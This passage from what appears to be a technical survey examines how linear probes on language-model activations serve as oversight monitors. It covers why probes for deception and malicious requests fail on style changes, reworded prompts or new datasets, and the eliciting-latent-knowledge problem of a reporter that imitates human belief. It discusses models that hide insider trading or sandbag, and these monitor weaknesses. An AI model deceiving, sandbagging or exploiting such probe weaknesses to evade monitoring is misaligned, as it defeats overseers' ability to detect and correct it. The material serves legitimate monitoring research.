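Counting stored bits overstates the capacity, because many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. Cover's formula gives a better value for P by counting the different sets of predictions the probe can produce. If there are C of them, the probe can carry at most log₂ C bits about the labels. For 150,000 examples, this comes to about 27,100 bits and lowers the limit to 75%. For 1,500 examples, it comes to 1,500 bits, one per example, so the limit still excludes nothing, which agrees with Cover's theorem that the probe can fit every labelling.

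Zhang and colleagues conclude that high training accuracy must reflect information in the model, but this holds only when P is small compared with N, and they do not estimate P. Their largest training sets had 20,000 examples, so the limit rules nothing out once a probe has about 14,400 bits, or roughly 900 16-bit weights. A linear readout from a model of the size they used has more weights than that, and they also trained a small adjustment to the model's input embeddings as part of each probe.

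Their experiments are stronger evidence than the limit. They trained the same kind of probe on a model with random weights and tested it on new problems. On the hardest true-or-false puzzles about who lives in which house, this probe scored 52%, compared with 60% for a probe on the pre-trained model and 50% for guessing. But on syllogisms with four possible answers, probes on the random model scored 55% and 57% at the two easier levels, against 25% for guessing. Since the test problems were new, these probes had evidently learned part of the task from training rather than memorised examples.

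### Perfect fits in practice

Linear probes often fit their training data perfectly on real activations. In *RAPTOR*, a study of how to fit linear probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers. For each combination, they trained linear classifiers with almost no penalty on large weights. At least one classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations (90.5%).

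Some training runs ended with convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues call the test a diagnostic, not a definitive certificate. However, a classifier that makes no errors proves separability even if training did not converge. The warnings therefore cast doubt mainly on the 16 combinations that failed, some of which may also be separable.

The test used only the true labels, so it cannot show whether the classifiers memorised them or detected a property the model represents. Accuracy on new examples is more informative. The table gives the range across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using the layer with the best validation accuracy for each model.

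| Dataset | Layers separable in training | Test accuracy, fixed penalty | Test accuracy, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (statements about cities) | 26 of 28 | 98.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.9% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 of 28 | 91.7–94.0% | 93.2–94.8% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 of 28 | 88.3–96.0% | 89.6–96.5% |
| CounterFact (true and false facts) | 22 of 28 | 73.4–89.6% | 80.0–90.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 of 28 | 68.3–72.6% | 74.1–79.0% |
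| CommonClaim (general claims) | 24 of 28 | 65.2–70.4% | 71.6–74.6% |

Cities and HateXplain were separable at the same number of layers, but test accuracy was about 99% on Cities and below 80% on HateXplain. Training accuracy would not have predicted this difference.

The tuned penalty comes from Gao and colleagues' own method, ridge-adaptive logistic regression. When the training data are separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution. Once w and b separate the data, multiplying both by 10 keeps every example on the correct side and lowers the loss, so the weights can keep growing as long as the fitting continues. A penalty on ‖w‖² (a "ridge" penalty) makes the solution finite. The method first rescales each entry of the activations to have the same spread. It then tries 100 penalty strengths, ranging from a hundredth of the fixed penalty in the table to 10,000 times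 it, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, and refits the probe on the training and validation data together.

Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The gain was about 3 to 8 points on HateXplain and CommonClaim, where test accuracy was lowest, and there was no gain on Cities. We would expect this pattern if the penalty works by limiting memorisation.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on names from the training data. They grouped the CounterFact statements by subject, so that no subject appeared in both training and testing. Average accuracy was 84.3% with ordinary splits and 85.8% with grouped splits, so familiar names do not explain the scores.

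Gao and colleagues also analysed ridge regression mathematically for idealised Gaussian data and found that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions, N/d. In tests on real activations, predictions based on this theory had a median correlation of 0.90 with the measured accuracy. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because the tests varied N but kept d fixed for each model and layer, so they cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having more examples. The correlations were also the best found over a range of penalty strengths.

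### Why a perfect fit can still generalise

Cover's theorem counts every hyperplane that separates the training data, including those that pass very close to some of the points. Limiting the size of the weights rules out many of these. Suppose a probe gives every positive training example a score of at least 1 and every negative one a score of at most −1. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, is then at least 1/‖w‖, so small weights guarantee a wide margin.

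Teo and colleagues measure the capacity of such probes by their Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one assigns each of N examples a random label of +1 or −1, multiplies each label by the probe's score and averages the products. The complexity is the highest average any permitted probe can reach, itself averaged over many random labellings. If ‖w‖ is at most L and each activation has length R, the complexity is at most LR/√N. The number of dimensions, d, matters only indirectly, because wider activations are often longer. If their entries are normally distributed, R grows with √d and the limit becomes proportional to L√(d/N).

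A standard margin bound turns this into a guarantee about new examples of the same kind. With high probability, the error rate on them is at most the share of training examples whose scores do not reach ±1 on the correct side, plus 2LR/√N, plus a small term that shrinks as N grows. For 1,500 activations of length 1, all at right angles to one another, fitting random labels with scores of ±1 requires ‖w‖ = √1,500, or about 39. The margin is then only 1/39 and the bound exceeds 100%, as it should, because no probe can predict random labels on new examples. If a real concept separates the same number of examples with a margin of one third, L is 3 and the bound is about 15% plus the small term. The bound is the same whether the activations have 4,096 entries or 40,000.

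However, margin bounds are loose. At a margin of one tenth, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 52% on the error rate, which is too high to be useful, although the actual error could be far lower.

Even without a penalty, the usual fitting procedure tends to produce wide margins. Soudry et al. (2018) studied gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They proved that on separable data with the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, but the direction of w approaches that of the separating hyperplane with the widest margin. The approach is very slow, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the number of steps. This result helps explain why an unpenalised probe can generalise when infinitely many hyperplanes fit its training data. It does not rule out memorisation, because gradient descent also approaches the widest-margin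 hyperplane when the labels are random but separable, however narrow that margin is.

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In 2020, Bartlett and co-authors gave conditions for it in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a yes or no. They studied the exact fit with the smallest weights. The overfitting is harmless if the data vary widely in a few directions and slightly in many others, and these weak directions far outnumber the examples. The fit then spreads the noise across the weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new data. An overseer cannot rely on this when the data change. If activations in use vary more along the weak directions than the training activations did, noise that had no visible effect in testing could alter the probe's scores.

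The spread of the activations also affects probes that involve no optimisation, such as the difference of means. Suppose the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variances v₁, v₂, … along perpendicular directions. Their effective number of dimensions is m = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …). If N training examples are labelled at random, with half getting each label, a difference-of-means probe classifies a fraction of about Φ(√(m/N)) of them correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all 4,096 directions vary equally, m is 4,096 and the probe gets about 95% of 1,500 random labels right. If a few directions dominate and m is 100, it gets about 60% right, although it still has 4,096 weights.

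Builders can deliberately reduce the number of dimensions, for example by keeping only some principal components (the directions of greatest variation). Alain and Bengio randomly selected 1,000 numbers, which lowers the halfway point in Cover's theorem to 2,002 examples. Hewitt and Liang's rank constraint, however, has no effect on a probe with a single list of weights.

Lower capacity can also reduce accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, difference-of-means directions hardly changed when the researchers left out a fifth of the training data. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity between directions from different subsets was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the tuned ridge method. But the difference-of-means probes were 4.0 points less accurate on average at their best layers.

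The number of weights sets only an upper limit on how much a probe can memorise. Its effective capacity also depends on the size of its weights relative to the length of the activations, and on the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. The share of the training set it can memorise depends on how this capacity compares with the number of independently labelled texts. A probe that reads four layers under a strong penalty has four times as many weights as a probe that reads one layer with no penalty, but it can still memorise less.

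## Spurious features that a linear probe picks up

A probe can learn the wrong feature even if it memorises none of its training data. When a spurious feature matches the label throughout that data, limiting the probe's capacity favours whichever feature is easier to read, which is often the spurious one. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that some early probes for truthfulness failed on changes as simple as negating a statement. This suggests that the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

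### An example with two features

The following illustration, with invented numbers, differs from the earlier role-play example in that the spurious feature is stronger than the intended one. Let u and v be directions at right angles, each of length 1. The intended feature, deception, lies along u, and a spurious feature, say a defensive tone, lies along v. The label y is +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. In the training data the two features always occur together and the spurious one is three times as strong, so every activation is

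h = y(u + 3v)

All the deceptive examples are at u + 3v and all the honest ones at −(u + 3v). The boundary with the widest margin lies halfway between these two points, perpendicular to the line joining them, so w is proportional to u + 3v. The difference of means gives the same direction. With w = u + 3v and b = 0, the deceptive examples score 10, of which u contributes 1 and v contributes 9.

Now suppose that tone is independent of deception when the probe is used. Activations become yu + 3sv, where s is +1 for a defensive tone and −1 for a plain one. The score is then y + 9s.

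| Text | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, defensive tone | 10 | Deceptive (right) |
| Deceptive, plain tone | −8 | Honest (wrong) |
| Honest, defensive tone | 8 | Deceptive (wrong) |
| Honest, plain tone | −10 | Honest (right) |

If the four kinds of text are equally common, the probe misclassifies half of them, which is no better than guessing. Its AUROC is still 0.75, because a deceptive text scores higher than an honest one in three of the four pairings.

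A stronger penalty on large weights does not help. All the training activations lie on one line, so any part of w at right angles to that line adds to ‖w‖² without changing any training score. Penalised logistic regression therefore gives w = c(u + 3v) for every penalty strength λ. Raising λ shrinks c and moves the probabilities towards 0.5, but every text stays on the same side of the boundary. More training examples of the same kind would not change the direction of w either.

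If the training data include even one counterexample at y(u − 3v), where tone and deception disagree, the widest-margin probe becomes w = u and ignores tone. A strong penalty makes the probe rely on tone again. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches the difference of means, which is u + 2.4v if 10% of the examples in each class are counterexamples. The score in use is then y + 7.2s, so tone decides the classification. Regularisation helps against memorisation, but it can also preserve a shortcut that an unpenalised probe would have dropped.

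Real activations also contain noise, which can prevent counterexamples from stopping a probe's reliance on a spurious feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, simulated 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the correct label. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and the other 298 were random. A logistic regression classifier labelled every training example correctly. On test data where the large number agreed with the label in only 10% of cases, its accuracy was below 40%, although it could have scored 100% by using the first number alone. The classifier relied on the large number for the roughly 900 training examples where it agreed with the label, and fitted the other 100 or so by memorising their noise.

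Puli and colleagues proved that the widest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is strong enough, the counterexamples are few enough and there are enough noisy dimensions. A strong feature needs only a small weight to produce a wide margin, so the classifier can also put some weight on noise. It can rely more on the shortcut even when it has fewer weights than training examples, and they also observed this with a weight penalty. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports shortcut learning in linear networks trained with squared error, where the margin plays no such role, so wide margins are not the only cause.

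Puli and colleagues' remedy is a loss function that pushes all the examples towards the same margin. It reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. It would have no effect in the two-feature example, where every training example already has the same margin. The remedy works only if the features disagree in some of the training examples.

### Directions that transfer between kinds of deception

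In a real model, the better direction can be available to a probe that does not choose it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 role-play responses that GPT-4o had labelled as deceptive or honest. They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each response. They then tested the probe on three other datasets:

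- Insider Trading Report, in which the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm, in which the model has already hidden its use of inside information and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging, in which the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

For comparison, a separate probe was trained on each test dataset and scored on held-out parts of it. The inputs to these probes were limited to the first 100 principal components (directions of greatest variation) of the role-play data.

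| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test dataset within 100 role-play components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 components therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets. The role-play probe had given its weight to other features.

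To find out whether any probe fitted to role-play could do better, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100 components in turn. Each time, fit a probe to the role-play data using only the components selected so far and the new one.
3. Keep the component that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset.
4. Repeat until no component improves AUROC by more than 0.001.

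A search selected components using four fifths of the test dataset, and the probe was scored on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average. This raised AUROC to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. The search needs labels from the test dataset, and an overseer who had them could train a probe on them directly. These figures are therefore an upper limit on what a better choice of components could achieve.

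Which components a probe used mattered more than how many it used. Yoo and Skapars also fitted probes to the same number of components, but chose the ones with the most variation. These probes matched the ones from the greedy search on Insider Trading Confirm but did much worse on the other two datasets, so simply shrinking the probe did not remove the shortcut.

Two simpler ways of selecting components also failed. Selecting those with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same results as using the full activations. Selecting those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the test dataset worked well for Insider Trading Report but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both datasets but with opposite signs, so a weight fitted to role-play has the wrong sign for the test dataset.

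An overseer without labels needs another way to select components. Yoo and Skapars used a second language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge. For each component, they showed the judge the eight role-play examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest. The judge described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers told it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific wording. No component scored above 6, so they ran the judge twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

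A probe on these 19 components reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search. On Sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. On both, it did better than a probe on the 19 components with the most variation and a probe on the other 81 components. Insider Trading Confirm left little room for improvement.

The judge's descriptions suggest what the role-play probe had learned. Only one of the five components with the largest weights in that probe got the top rating. The judge described others as reflecting an explicit "No" or a forceful style. A component with a top rating separated denial and deflection from specific detail, a contrast that could plausibly occur in many kinds of deception. But the greedy search also selected, for two of the three datasets, a component that the judge rated only 3 and that seemed to separate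 talk of medical leave from talk of projects. Either the judge had underrated this component or the search had picked up a coincidence.

The study covers one model, one layer and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the selected components while the model was running, so they have no causal evidence that these components represent what the judge described. The improvement on Sandbagging is small, and an AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a useful monitor. Still, both successful methods added information that the role-play labels lacked. The greedy search used labels from the test dataset, and the judge used its general knowledge of deception.

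### Deception probes and changes of style

More varied training data can also supply the missing information. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Linear probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out questions for all four models.

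The study then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Across eight styles, the average AUROC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, from the smallest model to the largest, so the probe on the largest model did no better than chance. According to the study, the probes had relied on differences in wording between the honest and deceptive answers, and larger models remove more of those differences because they follow a style instruction more faithfully.

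For the 4B and 27B models, new probes were trained on ordinary answers plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). On the other four styles (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic), their average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The study takes this as evidence that narrow training data caused the collapse.

That conclusion is too strong, because in the second experiment the probes trained without any style variation also did well.

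| Average AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ordinary answers only | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, ordinary answers only | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, with four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the second experiment, adding styles raised AUROC by about 0.06 for both models. Most of the 27B model's apparent recovery comes from a change of layer, since the probe read layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second. The new layer was selected during the style-varied training, so varied data may have helped with that choice too. Someone building a probe with only ordinary answers would have had little basis for choosing a layer, because nearly all of them gave an AUROC above 0.99.

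Varying the style left another shortcut in place, and training on more styles cannot remove it, because the deceptive answers in every style came with an instruction to deceive. Between 29% and 41% of these answers, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. A probe that detected lying should give these failed lies lower scores than successful ones. But the probe separated both kinds from honest answers equally well, with AUROCs of 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones on the 4B model. It apparently detected that the model had instructions to lie. That could be useful in a monitor for bad intentions, but a model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction in its prompt.

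The probes also failed on other kinds of deception. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. In the second test, it scored the honest answer higher than the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs. Refitting the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception did not improve the average.

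The study concludes from a separate test that one direction is not enough to detect deception. A probe that used only the first principal component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model. With five components the range was 0.908 to 0.990, and with fifty the AUROC was at least 0.994. However, a linear probe on fifty components still computes a single weighted sum, so it too uses one direction in activation space. The test shows that the direction of greatest variation is not enough, because the signal is spread over several components. A builder who keeps only the first component to limit the probe's capacity will lose much of the signal. The failures on other datasets are better evidence against a single direction for all deception, although they show only that the fitted directions did not transfer.

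### Probes for malicious requests

A monitor for malicious requests reads the user's text, so it can easily rely on shortcuts based on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one dataset of harmless instructions (Alpaca) and one of malicious requests. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between classes, fitted to the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets but often fell sharply on new datasets.

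| Model and malicious training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

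HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious requests, so the last two columns give the share of requests that the probe caught. A probe with 99.4% accuracy in the usual test caught 0.4% of those in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Wording alone was almost enough to separate the classes, so the probes' high scores were no evidence that they had detected anything beyond wording. The comparison did not include new datasets, so it cannot show that the probes and the naive Bayes classifier relied on the same words.

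In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious requests with harmless ones but kept the form of the requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about 79% of the altered AdvBench requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the altered requests, the probe correctly classified 96% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. This is plausible, because no harmless training example was phrased that way. But they had instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Paraphrasing may therefore have made odd sentences more natural as well as changing their form.

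The probes also reacted to individual words. Wang and colleagues tested them on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-positive rate was between 40% and 80%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of each dataset, so the problem was not a failure to recognise harm. The probes performed poorly on new data whether they read the first, middle or last layer. On the original datasets, a probe reading the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have undergone very little processing, was already 97.9% accurate, so a builder choosing a layer by that score would have had almost no reason to look for one that represented harm.

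These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so low accuracy could mean that the probe ranks requests wrongly, or that it ranks them well but all the scores have shifted. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a large shift. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed may have the same cause. An overseer would miss unsafe requests in either case, but could correct a shift by changing the threshold, while correcting a wrong ranking would require a new probe.

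### What more varied data repaired

Wang and colleagues' probes were trained on only one source of malicious requests, so an obvious remedy is to use many. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total and trained linear probes on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When Fomin tested it on each dataset after training on the others, AUROC was 0.912. This is far better than chance, so some of what the probe learned from many sources carried over to new datasets. But across the four models, leaving out whole datasets lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.165.

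The gap appeared only when prompts came from a new source. Memorisation cannot explain it, because the probe did almost perfectly in cross-validation on prompts it had never seen, and 105,000 examples are far more than a linear probe of this width can memorise. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to label it. A separate classifier could identify the source from the activations with 89% accuracy. However, the mixed datasets also had a gap, so single-label sources do not fully explain it.

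Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to look for the features responsible. Fomin then compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets with its weight when one dataset was left out. A feature counted as a dataset shortcut if its weight shrank sharply or changed sign, and between 28% and 44% of the most important features met this test. None of four fixes closed the gap: reweighting the examples, balancing the classes, penalizing recognition of the source dataset during training, and removing the directions that identified it. Those directions partly overlap with the ones that carry information about harm, so it is hard to remove them without losing some of that information.

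Choosing examples to break a particular correlation worked better against that correlation. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so a probe trained on it cannot rely on those words alone. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes had evidently learned something beyond vocabulary.

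Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, where the probes' AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier's was 0.640. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Training on XSTest had weakened the link between alarming words and the label, but it had not taught the probes to distinguish real harm from apparent harm in prompts written by other people.

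Builders can also change the activations instead of the training examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with an instruction to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on average, with larger gains for Llama and Gemma than for Qwen, whose scores were already high. The gain was similar whether the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign" or "A" and "B", although naming the real classes did help when the threshold allowed very few false positives. Most of the improvement did not depend on mentioning harm, so it is weak evidence that the probe had started to detect harm, which David and Fomin do not claim.

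## From examples people can label to cases they cannot

Developers who notice that a probe relies on a shortcut can collect examples where the shortcut fails, as long as someone can label them correctly. But overseers also want probes to work on cases nobody can label, such as a plan too complicated for its reviewers to follow. The labelled examples then have to come from easier cases, and testing the probe on held-out easy cases cannot show whether it will work on hard ones.

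### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video may look good only because a thief has left a fake diamond or tampered with the camera. If the predictor accounts for tampering when it predicts the video, information about the tampering should exist somewhere in its computation.

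To get at that information, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get every training question right:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
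- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened. If the tampering fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If people mislabel 30 scenes out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 970. Careful labelling may not prevent such mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task at which language models are much better than people. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

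### Why simple reporters looked promising

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a full model of how people reason about what they see, whereas the direct translator only has to map the predictor's representations to the things people ask about. They also considered training a reporter to answer only one fixed question, which is close to what an oversight probe does. The direct translator then needs only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs most of its model of human reasoning.

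Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The complexity of the human simulator depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. Translation can become more complex without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, working out how many people are in it may take a long computation. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the penalty favors it.

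Other penalties ran into similar difficulties.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Long computation | The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Human reasoning about the training scenes may be easy, and translation from a huge predictor slow |
| Reading results from late in the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the video | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether the theft happens |
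| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator needs only the video | A human simulator can check for its own predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | The human simulator reports obvious tampering but misses hidden tampering in a nearly identical scene | A reporter can aim to look consistent on whatever checks people are able to apply |

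These counterexamples describe possible failures, not forecasts. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. They still thought it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce the direct translator in practice.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe several that resemble ways of limiting a probe's capacity. One was to penalise a reporter for reading many activations, but predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than establishing what is true. Another was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, but the most compact summary might contain only what a person would believe about the scene.

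A third proposal was to require that the reporter's answers change only slightly when the activations change slightly. A linear probe with small weights already meets this requirement, because its score can change by at most ‖w‖ times the distance the activation moves. ARC objects that the predictor may store its picture of the world in something like sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would sometimes have to change its answer abruptly in response to a small change in the activations.

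### The human simulator as a direction

A linear probe computes one weighted sum, so it has far too little capacity to simulate a person by itself. But low capacity does not stop it from reading out what a reader would believe if the monitored model has already worked this out, which is useful for a model trained to predict human writing. If that result lies along a direction in the activations, the human simulator is as simple as the direct translator, since each is a single list of weights.

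Suppose t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and b is +1 if the labeller would believe the statement and −1 otherwise. Let u and v be directions at right angles, each of length 1, and let the model represent belief twice as strongly as truth:

h = tu + 2bv

The labels always equal b because labellers write down what they believe. On easy cases t and b agree, so the training examples lie at u + 2v and −(u + 2v). The probe with the widest margin therefore has w proportional to u + 2v. A false statement that fools the labeller has t = −1 and b = +1, so its score is −1 + 4 = 3 and the probe classifies it as true.

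If the labeller mistakenly accepts a single false statement, this adds an example labelled "true" at −u + 2v. The widest-margin probe then becomes proportional to v and ignores truth altogether. Noise and regularisation would make the change less abrupt in a real probe, but it would go in the same direction. One counterexample removed the shortcut in the earlier example with tone and deception, but this one removes the intended feature because its label is wrong.

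A builder can avoid this by creating cases that would fool an ordinary labeller but where the builder knows the truth, and labelling them correctly. These cases cover only the deceptions the builder can devise, and a more capable model might produce others that fool the builder too.

### Probes trained without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one response is to do without them. In 2022, Burns and co-authors proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", it looks for a probe that minimises

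[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two texts. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects one of the two. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The hope was that few features in a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

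Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms zero. For example, the feature could be whether the question contains the letter z. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain a z, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the others, both terms are zero for every question. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

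The experiments used the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. First, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, then separated the prompts by this word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and in many runs the probe identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

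In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

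In another experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies while doing well on other topics. The other two methods mostly continued to identify the correct topic. Word matching cannot explain the CCS result, because Alice had not yet answered, but a feature that simply reversed the answer for companies could.

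Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The setup favored supervised probes, because Alice's stated opinions were random and disagreed with the correct labels on about half the reviews, which gave the probe many counterexamples. If Alice had supplied the labels, the same method would have produced a probe for her opinion.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, updated these tests with Llama 3.1 models and a wider range of methods. One method was an easy-to-hard probe, trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to solutions of school mathematics problems. Every method performed worse when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Changing the tense of a solution made hardly any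 difference, and the models represent tense much less prominently than the character's agreement.

The prompt did little to steer the methods towards the right feature. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods were poor at detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, even when half of the training examples were malicious. They attribute this partly to features such as the length of the answer. Training one probe on labelled easy cases and unlabelled hard cases together helped only sometimes.

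An overseer might never notice such a failure, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels. Testing on a standard benchmark would not expose the failure either if the benchmark lacked a competing feature.

### A keyword that makes a model answer wrongly

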